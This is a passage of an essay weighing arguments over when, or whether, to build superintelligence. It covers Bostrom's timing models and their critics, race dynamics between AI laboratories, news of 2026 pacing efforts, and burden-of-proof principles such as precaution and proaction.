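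A simplified version shows why. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at today's standard of living six times as much as the goods they consume in it. The planner chooses a stopping date to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by the wellbeing survivors enjoy from then on. At the best date, the wellbeing gained from another year of growth equals the expected wellbeing lost to another year of risk.

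In this model, γ applies to consumption instead of years of life. If γ is 0, an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them, and if γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.

| γ | How long to run the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
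| 0 | For ever | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

These figures are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. People who are already fairly comfortable have a lot to lose and, if γ is high, not much to gain. In this example, when γ is 2, no amount of wealth could raise wellbeing by more than a sixth, so even unlimited wealth tomorrow would justify a risk of at most 14%.

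Jones also found that people could tolerate much more risk if the AI lowered death rates as well. Extra years of life add to wellbeing even if there is a limit to how much a person can enjoy in one year. A company that promises only abundance and economic growth therefore can't use Bostrom's break-even risk to justify its work, because that figure assumes AI would stop people ageing.

### Priority to the worst off

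An average conceals large differences between people. An old or sick person has less time to wait. By Bostrom's formula, again with a risk that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 48% for somebody with 10 years to live and 13% for somebody with 60. Poor or miserable people also have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain if it succeeds.

Many philosophers and policy analysts hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours launching superintelligence earlier, because most of the people it gives extra weight to would be badly harmed by a delay.

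Whether giving extra weight to the badly off favors an earlier or later launch depends on who counts as badly off. Counting people with few years left gives extra weight to the old and favors launching sooner, while counting people who have lived only a short time so far gives it to the young and favors launching later. Bostrom rejects the second idea with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. It is hard to believe that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less so far. He prefers to consider a person's whole lifespan, which in rich countries again gives more weight to the old, since today's young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress.

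Bostrom also considers the view that about 70 years is a full life and that more years add little. This view would favour a much later launch, because the young would be risking years they have not yet had and the old would have little to gain. He thinks people find it attractive because old age at present often means illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but not that they would value their 900th year as much as their 80th.

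### Whether future people count

The paper's most important assumption is that only existing people matter, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom states it in the subtitle and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

The effect is very large. Take a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and keep Bostrom's other assumptions from his second model:

| What people care about | Best delay | Risk at launch |
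|---|---|---|
| Only the life expectancy of people alive now | 8 months | 19% |
| The same, but they give up a tenth of it to make humanity safer | 11 years | 6% |
| Only whether humanity survives in the long run | 29 years | Under 1% |

The last row assumes a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of human extinction from causes other than superintelligence. This risk replaces the 2.5% death rate in the formula because individual deaths don't end humanity. The middle row shows that even modest concern for the far future changes the answer. A fairly small sacrifice would allow a long delay and remove about two-thirds of the risk.

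*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs the danger of waiting against that of launching. It found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher one. Taking humanity's future into account therefore doesn't require waiting until superintelligence is perfectly safe.

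In the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic said that the person-affecting view was a bad basis for public decisions, because earlier generations could have used it to justify staking everything on very slim chances of immortality, and we might not be here if they had. Bostrom answered that he wasn't claiming the view was correct or endorsing it overall. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

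The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. That seems right, and the middle row of the table shows why the difference matters. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people asked in the simplest way did not consider extinction uniquely bad. But extinction could still be worth a great deal of effort to avoid, even if it isn't uniquely bad.

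Bostrom's defence of working out one view at a time is reasonable, and philosophers often work this way. But he sometimes states his conclusion without the condition it depends on. His abstract says that superintelligence is "not like playing Russian roulette", but his argument shows only that surgery is a better comparison for someone who ignores future people.

### Consent and distribution

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's models are based on people's wellbeing and largely leave out what they want. He expects that if you asked ordinary people what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would reject 95%, 20% and even 1%, and would think you were insane for asking. Häggström argues that dismissing their answers because they are confused about their own interests would be paternalism with very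 high stakes.

Bostrom discusses people's love for others. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but the grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake, so he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that he also cares about people who haven't been born yet, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out.

Häggström also finds it shocking that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of the risk from launching a superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

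A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar point about the surgery comparison. Bostrom answered that a patient who has the final say may still want someone to set out the options, and that one can study the consequences of a launch without deciding who should choose it. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that no one can treat the calculation as permission to launch. I have a reason to accept a treatment that would raise my life expectancy, but that doesn't entitle a stranger to give it to me while I'm asleep.

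Häggström suspects that Bostrom wants to publish a paper that encourages haste and then tell anyone who complains that he was only exploring an assumption. Bostrom states that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. But he also sums it up in a slogan about moving quickly, which readers are more likely to remember than the disclaimer.

Another problem is that the models treat a 20% chance that everybody dies the same as a certainty that 20% of people die. Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe can stand for the expected share of people killed. A critic concluded that the simplest model would therefore favour killing 97% of people if the other 3% could then expect to live for 1,400 years, which nearly everyone would call monstrous. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be different from letting a risky technology go ahead, even when the numbers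 match, and that the critic's version would leave the survivors and the dead with wildly unequal lives. Both replies are fair, but they also imply that life expectancy alone cannot settle whether a launch would be right.

In the models, everybody gets the benefits. Suppose instead that a poor person had a 1 in 100 chance of receiving the anti-ageing treatment, and would otherwise live the usual 40 years. Their life expectancy after a successful launch would be 53.6 years, and their break-even risk would be 25% instead of 97%. Bostrom leaves aside who would gain most, but his argument from priority to the worst off depends on the answer, because the gamble favours the poor only if they are likely to share in the benefits.

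The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. One commenter worried that a few powerful people might align superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of life that was as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the break-even risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 49%.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

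Bostrom accepts that his argument for haste depends on there being no other way to stop people dying of old age. He says that if we became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to launch it in 50 years' time, once safety research had minimised the risk.

In his second model, if the death rate dropped by 90% at once, so that people could expect to live 400 years, the best time to launch would be much later. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, it would be best to wait nearly 24 years, until the risk was 1.7%, instead of eight months, when it would be 19%.

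Bostrom works through several cases of this kind but never estimates how likely they are, so they don't affect his main results. Critics rightly considered this a serious omission. More modest advances also matter, because each one reduces the harm of waiting. In reply to commenters, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. He thinks progress on it has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

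One of the best arguments for superintelligence, that it could save people who are now dying, is also a reason to try other ways of saving them first. Researchers could put their existing models and some of their money into research on ageing. If that worked, it would save lives directly and allow more time to make superintelligence safe. If it failed, the case for superintelligence would be stronger, since one of the alternatives would be gone. Bostrom's calculation therefore depends heavily on the comparison with narrow systems, which AI companies rarely make.

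### Option value

Someone who makes an irreversible decision just before useful information arrives gives up what economists call option value, the value of being able to choose later, when they know more.

Suppose a successful launch is worth 100, carrying on without superintelligence is worth 40, and extinction is worth 0. The system has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being fatal, so launching now is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 on average. Now suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the system was safe, but the delay would lower the value of either outcome by 2. Developers could then launch only if the system was safe. That is worth (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 40) − 2 = 86 on average, so waiting is better than launching now, even though launching now is much better than never launching.

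The advantage depends on two conditions:

- The launch is irreversible. If developers could switch off a dangerous system before it did any harm, they could launch now, find out, and go back to 40 if they had to. That would be worth 88, so they would have no reason to wait.
- The test tells them something. If it didn't, the year's delay would only reduce the value of launching from 80 to 78.

In Bostrom's simplest model, never launching is worth only 40 years out of a possible 1,400, or about 3 on this scale. Finding out that a system is dangerous would therefore be of little use if developers could only abandon it. The information is valuable mainly because they could repair the system and launch it later.

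Bostrom's more detailed models are about when such information arrives. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones. He supposes the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. At those rates it roughly halves in 16 months. The best pause is often between four and 16 months, and it can be best to reach AGI sooner so that this faster research can begin, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

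The case for hurrying depends on this pattern, and he gives sensible reasons to expect it but no measurements. If the hardest safety problems took years of theory that researchers could do just as well before the system exists, building it early would gain much less. The strategy also requires developers to stop once they have the system, when they would have the most to lose by stopping.

In Bostrom's last model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The initial risk could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, and developers run a new test each time their work has cut it by a fifth. A system with a 20% risk of causing catastrophe fails the test 20% of the time, so developers can use the tests to identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one of the eight cases he tried, testing lengthened the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and reduced the average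 risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortened the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raised the risk, because developers no longer had to hold back systems that kept passing. Testing improved the overall outcome in both cases. Bostrom says that tests are worth having only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Option value can't justify waiting forever. If the people in charge are always young enough to prefer another delay, they may postpone the launch indefinitely. Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. For example, it might come too early to be useful, or become a permanent ban. Computer hardware might also keep improving during a pause, so that progress would be dangerously sudden once the pause ended. These risks are reasons to say in advance what a pause is for and what result would end it.

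### What a calculation like this can justify

Bostrom tries starting risks from 1% to 99%, and safety research that ranges from useless to extremely fast, without estimating how risky a launch would be. His conclusions are therefore conditional. For example, if a launch today had a 20% chance of killing everyone, that risk fell by 10% a year, success gave everyone another 1,400 years on average, nothing else would help them live longer, and only people now alive mattered, then launching in eight months would maximise average life expectancy.

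An AGI programme using this argument would have to replace the "ifs" with its own figures. It should know some of these better than anyone else, such as how its systems perform in safety tests and how quickly the results are improving. It would need outside evidence for others, including how far superintelligence would lengthen lives and what medicine could achieve without it. If it could give no defensible figure for the risk, it couldn't use the model to decide what to do, and the outcome would depend on which side had the burden of proof.

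No experiment could settle what discount rate to use or how much weight to give future people. A company can state the values it used and show how much its answer changes under different values, but its expertise in building AI gives it no special authority to choose them for everyone else.

A programme that relied on this calculation would also have to accept its results when they were unwelcome. The same figures that would justify a launch at a 19% risk would rule one out at 25%, and figures that justified hurrying towards AGI would usually also require a pause once it was reached. If the programme published its figures beforehand, other people could check whether it had kept to them.

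## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A programme that can't defend any figure for the risk of AGI can still say that someone else will build it if the programme doesn't. In full, the argument has three premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI whatever this programme does.
2. This programme would build it better than whoever would otherwise get there first.
3. By taking part, this programme doesn't make AGI arrive sooner or make it more dangerous.

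If all three are true, people are better off with the programme in the race, even if AGI is a terrible idea. The argument therefore bears only on who should build AGI, not on whether it is worth building.

The third premise is stricter than it needs to be, because a programme can do some harm by joining and still do more good. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the programme stays out. If it joins, the extra competition raises that chance by two percentage points whoever finishes first, but its own system would be five points safer than a rival's. Joining then lowers the risk only if the programme has more than a 40% chance of finishing first. If its example also made rivals' systems three points safer, joining would lower the risk even if the programme had no chance of finishing first.

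### How Anthropic uses the argument

Laboratories seldom state this argument plainly. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) predicts rapid progress, says the company might prefer the change to take centuries, and concludes that it must "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". Its stated reason for working with the largest models is that safety researchers need to study them, since some dangers might appear only near human level. It never says outright that others would build the technology anyway, but its reason is much weaker if nobody else is going to build such models, because Anthropic could then avoid the dangers by not building them either.

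Amodei (2026) is more direct in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added that a company run on Anthropic's principles could make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist. He calls the mechanism a "race to the top". When people choose Anthropic over other companies because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell those companies, and he says the companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but there is at least one public example, reported in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

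Amodei admits that being ahead also "accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore pulls its rivals into both races at once, and that the safety standards at the "top" are still woefully inadequate. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a critic's list that includes $500 billion of computing deals and a new safety policy that drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Matuschak had complained in *Anthropic* that the 2023 statement discussed neither the company's incentives nor its effect on other laboratories. The third premise depends on both, and anecdotes about recruitment can't show which effect is larger.

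### Two kinds of inevitability

People who say AGI is inevitable may mean that if one programme stops, its rivals will carry on. Or they may mean that generality appears as models get bigger, whether or not anyone is aiming for it.

The claim that scaling leads to AGI has some support. In 2019, researchers who later founded Anthropic found that language models improve predictably with size and data. At the time they thought progress might stall on logical reasoning, transfer between tasks, long-term memory and other problems. By 2023 the company thought models had overcome several of these obstacles, including logical reasoning. This is better evidence that models can handle many kinds of task than that they can apply what they learn to new kinds. To show that scaling leads to AGI, someone would need to show that larger models keep improving on kinds of task missing from their training, all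 the way to human level.

Even then, generality would appear only if somebody chose to pay for training larger models, so technical inevitability can't establish the first premise without competitive inevitability. Technical inevitability is still a problem for people who want to stop at narrow systems, because a company that only wanted a better coding assistant might end up with AGI.

The claim that someone else will build AGI anyway needs evidence about how far behind particular rivals are, whether they would carry on alone, and whether a law or an agreement could stop them. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If he is right, one laboratory's departure would delay progress at the frontier by only months.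 But the others may be moving this fast partly because they are competing with that laboratory.

The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies now dominate the frontier and the rest will struggle to catch up. If so, an agreement between them could slow development considerably. American competition law makes such agreements difficult, and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei's plan would need an antitrust waiver. A government could grant one, so whether someone else will build it anyway is partly a political choice.

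### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

"It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, examines the general excuse that someone else will do the work anyway, which a person might use to justify a job developing weapons. Glover took the excuse seriously because he judged acts mainly by their consequences.

In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one person's bowl and plainly harms that person. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, even if that share is too small to notice. By the same principle, a laboratory that brings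 a dangerous technology forward by a few days can't count those days as nothing.

Replacement is a harder case, because if someone else would do exactly the same thing, refusing prevents nothing. Glover thought side effects mattered here, because one person's choice to refuse or go along may encourage others to do the same. He also discussed what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Someone who accepts this principle would refuse to build a dangerous machine even if refusing changed nothing. Glover was wary of it, since it can put a person's own moral purity above what happens to everyone else.

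The excuse is stronger for an engineer than for the engineer's employer, because a company can usually hire another engineer, while a leading laboratory is much harder to replace. If such a laboratory stopped, governments and competitors would notice.

### How rivalry changes the risk

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

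A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, as long as the victory is safe, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up will therefore overtake if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader won't choose a safety level above that. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*ne*), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

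The table gives the risk of disaster that follows from the model when μ is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more risk in every row. More information also raises the risk, especially with two teams, because a team that knows it is only just ahead has to skimp on safety to stay there. Less enmity lowers the risk. With two teams and full information, halving *e* cuts it from 42% to 23%.

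This counts against the third premise, since a new laboratory is one more team. But the teams in the model differ only in capability. They can't copy each other's safety methods or make agreements, so the model leaves out the race to the top. The result about information also concerns capabilities, so it gives no reason to hide precautions. A laboratory that could see its rivals taking precautions might feel safer taking its own.

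### When both sides would rather hold back

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Suppose instead that both sides, A and B, most prefer mutual restraint. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

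| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A should hold back if it expects B to hold back, and race if it expects B to race. Swapping the 3s and 4s turns this into a prisoner's dilemma, in which A should race whatever B does. In the game as shown, both sides may race only because each expects the other to, and their racing will then seem to confirm what each expected.

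The better choice depends on how much they trust each other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above one half. If being left behind were much worse, say −5 instead of 1, *p* would have to be above seven-eighths. An American who dreads a Chinese victory and one who doesn't can therefore both want mutual restraint most, but the first needs much better evidence that China will hold back.

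Sam Altman told reporters that pacing AI is "in everyone's interest", which is true in both games. A better test is whether a laboratory would still race if it knew everyone else had stopped. Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be safe. Only the first reason is about rivals. If the other two would lead him to reject even a universal pause, he is building AI because he thinks it is good, and the claim that someone else will build it adds little to his case.

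### Whether anyone slowed down in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. As The Decoder pointed out, they didn't ask for a pause or for the prohibition on superintelligence that campaigners had demanded in 2025. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge could raise *p* in the game above. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

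Amodei's September essay proposed evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then negotiation with authoritarian governments. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Altman agreed about pacing. Elon Musk thought that companies might withhold new capabilities from the public, but that research was unlikely to slow.

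Companies can hold back releases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. So a government can control who uses a model, but a company can keep improving a model it hasn't released.

Anthropic went further in November. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days before using an advanced new model to help build the next one, though Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

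Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check the new one. However, in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, so the delay is probably real. It is evidence that one laboratory can slow its own training, at least briefly. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so the delay doesn't show that the frontier slowed.

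Governments have been less willing. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. If Trump meant it, he would rather win than have both countries slow down. The prisoner's dilemma is then the better model of his position, and reassurance that China would slow down too wouldn't be enough to change his mind.

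The United States and China did at least agree in September to begin a dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. None of these measures limits how fast anyone develops AI. Three days before the meeting, Washington issued new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times'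 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

### Technologies that people held back

People have slowed dangerous technologies before. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely complied until attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following year. But the pause was short, the researchers mostly knew each other, and far less money was at stake than in AI.

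Bengio's *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* gives nuclear weapons as a precedent. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, but only nine have them today. Amodei compares his proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself to the SALT treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. The first SALT agreement froze the number of missile launchers in 1972 but didn't limit warheads, so both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. A limit on how soon a company may use a new model in research could fail in a similar way if the company made up the lost time elsewhere.

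The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons shows the risk of relying on trust. It had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. An AI agreement would need better checks, and embedded evaluators could provide some of these at companies willing to admit them.

The effort to build the atomic bomb began as a race against Germany. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would win, and he left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up. Nearly all his colleagues stayed. Researchers who say they are racing to build AGI only because of their rivals should say beforehand what they would do if those rivals dropped out.

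## Who has to prove what: rules for placing the burden of proof

Nobody can yet confidently say how dangerous AGI would be, how much good it would do, or whether rivals would carry on if one laboratory stopped. People still have to decide what to allow, and their decisions depend heavily on what they assume. Critics of AGI usually want developers to prove that it is safe, and defenders want the critics to prove that it is dangerous. Neither side can currently provide the proof the other demands, so the side that doesn't bear the burden of proof wins by default.

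### What a burden of proof settles

A rule about the burden of proof can settle who has to bring evidence, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens if nobody brings enough. A rule can change one of these without changing the others, though people tend to argue about all three at once. A drug company that wants to sell a new medicine has to run trials, the results have to satisfy a regulator, and the medicine stays off the market until they do. A government could instead run the trials itself, accept weaker results, or let the company sell the medicine during the trials.

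Klotz demands that proponents show AGI's risks to be manageable, but does not say what happens if they fail. Suppose a government tells an AI laboratory to publish its evidence that a new system is safe. This only settles who has to provide evidence, so the laboratory could publish a weak report and carry on. Even if the report had to convince independent experts and did not, the laboratory could carry on unless the government had also set a consequence for failing.

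The standard of proof can matter more than who has the burden. A developer who only had to show that catastrophe was less likely than not could get approval for a system with a 40% chance of killing everyone. Opponents who had to prove the danger, but only had to show a 1% risk, could easily stop the same system.

### Showing benefit and showing safety

Evidence of safety is different from evidence of benefit, because an AGI that could cure every cancer might still be too dangerous to build, and a perfectly safe one might not be worth the money. Different people usually ask for each kind. Nobody has to prove that a novel is needed before writing it, but a funder can ask for evidence of benefit because the same money could pay for something else. Regulators often ask only about safety, as they did at first under American drug law. From 1938, companies had to show that a new drug was safe,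 but they didn't have to show that it worked until after 1962.

With AGI, a regulator can't judge risk separately from benefit, because no developer will be able to show that the risk is zero. How much risk is acceptable depends on what people get in return and whether they could get it more safely. Accepting a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe for a better coding assistant would be outrageous, but accepting it to end most disease might be worth discussing if no safer route existed. A developer who can show only that the risk is small therefore has to show benefit as well.

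### The threshold rule

Suppose a government has to permit or forbid a project. Let *p* be the probability that the project is acceptable, meaning that it would do more good than harm. Let *H* be the loss from permitting it if it turns out to be unacceptable, and *B* the loss from forbidding it if it would have been acceptable. Permitting the project has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *H*, and forbidding it has an expected loss of *p* × *B*. Permitting it is better if

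(1 − *p*) × *H* < *p* × *B*, which means *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, roughly the standard in civil courts. The eighteenth-century judge William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

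The same rule gives very different answers about AGI to people who disagree about the stakes. These figures are only illustrative:

| | Loss if wrongly permitted (*H*) | Loss if wrongly forbidden (*B*) | Probability needed to permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critic who fears extinction | 999 | 1 | 99.9% |
| An enthusiast who expects mistakes to be fixable | 1 | 4 | 20% |

Suppose a critic and an enthusiast look at the same evidence and agree that a project is 90% likely to be acceptable. At that probability, going ahead makes sense only if wrongly permitting the project is less than nine times as bad as wrongly forbidding it. The critic, who thinks it is more than nine times as bad, should forbid the project, while the enthusiast, who thinks it is less, should permit it.

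The rule also explains why they disagree about who has the burden. Suppose that before anyone brings evidence, both would put the probability at 50%. The default answer is then no by the critic's threshold, so developers have to bring evidence, but yes by the enthusiast's, so opponents have to bring it. Their disagreement about the burden of proof is therefore largely about *H* and *B*, though people can also start from different probabilities, and some think it wrong to impose a risk on people without their consent, even when the odds are good.

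Someone who treats extinction as infinitely bad gets a threshold of 100%, so no evidence could be enough. Using the rule this way can't be sensible, because it would forbid anything with the slightest chance of leading to extinction. That might include a ban on AGI, if AGI could have prevented some other disaster.

*B* also depends on how long the refusal lasts. If *H* is 1,000 and a permanent ban would lose 100, the threshold is about 91%. If the government will review the ban in a year and a year's delay loses only 2, the threshold rises to 99.8%. A temporary ban is therefore easier to justify than a permanent one, provided that the government actually reviews it. For anyone who expects temporary bans to become permanent, *B* is still 100.

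How much proof people want also depends on what they stand to gain or lose. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) describes companies that profit from acting early without bearing the full cost of contamination, and people who would rather wait until they know more about the danger to their water. Similarly, an AGI company's shareholders would collect much of the profit but share the risk of catastrophe with everyone else. A government that used the company's *H* and *B* would leave out most of the people its decision affects.

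### Precaution, proaction and free inquiry

Governments adopted the most influential version of the precautionary principle, Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Writers call this weak precaution. It removes one excuse for doing nothing but does not specify who has to prove what.

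The best-known strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) dates the meeting to January 1998. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement*, another copy of the text, calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious or irreversible. It adds that the proponent of an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. That rule matters a great deal for AGI, but the inclusion of less serious harm hardly matters, since the harm people fear from AGI is about as serious as harm can be.

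The philosopher Max More instead put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which grew out of an online summit held by his Extropy Institute, starts from the freedom to innovate, counts lost opportunities as a harm of restriction, and gives known threats priority over hypothetical ones. More argues that if people had applied precaution widely in the past, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

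As More argues, people often learn by acting. X-rays injured some of the people who first worked with them, and hospitals learned from those injuries to use shields and smaller doses. But people can learn from a mistake only if enough of them survive it, and critics of AGI doubt that enough would.

More's principle allows restrictions on a technology, including AGI, when the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, and it gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones. Somebody who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of causing extinction could accept the whole principle and still support a ban. The principle helps developers mainly when nobody can estimate the risk well.

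An older and narrower rule presumes in favour of free inquiry. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1869 that the burden of proof falls on people who are against liberty, and many scientists would say the same about limits on research, with good reason. Nobody can predict which ideas will be useful, and officials who can stop research on vague grounds may stop it for bad reasons.

| Rule | Who has to bring evidence | What happens while the evidence is unclear |
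|---|---|---|
| *Rio Declaration* | Left open | Governments can't use uncertainty as an excuse to put off cost-effective measures |
| *Wingspread Statement* | Whoever proposes the activity | People take precautionary measures |
| *The Proactionary Principle* | Whoever proposes a restriction | The activity goes ahead |
| Presumption in favour of free inquiry | Whoever wants to restrict research | The research goes ahead, but nobody has to fund it |

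The presumption in favour of free inquiry protects some work on AGI better than the rest. A mathematician who proves a theorem about learning endangers nobody. Training a very large model is harder to classify, because it is an experiment that also creates the thing people fear. Liberal societies forbid dangerous experiments on people who haven't agreed to them, however much the experimenters might learn. If a training run could endanger outsiders, the fact that it is research isn't enough to justify it.

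The Wingspread participants and More disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, but both want decision-makers to examine the alternatives, including doing nothing. AGI companies rarely do this. A company that followed either rule would have to compare AGI with narrow systems.

### What Klotz has to add

Klotz calls his version of the precautionary principle the "strongest formulation", but it is close to the Rio Declaration's. He writes that when an action threatens serious or irreversible harm, the lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautionary measures. His version is slightly stronger because it drops the condition that the measures must be cost-effective, but it still doesn't mention the burden of proof.

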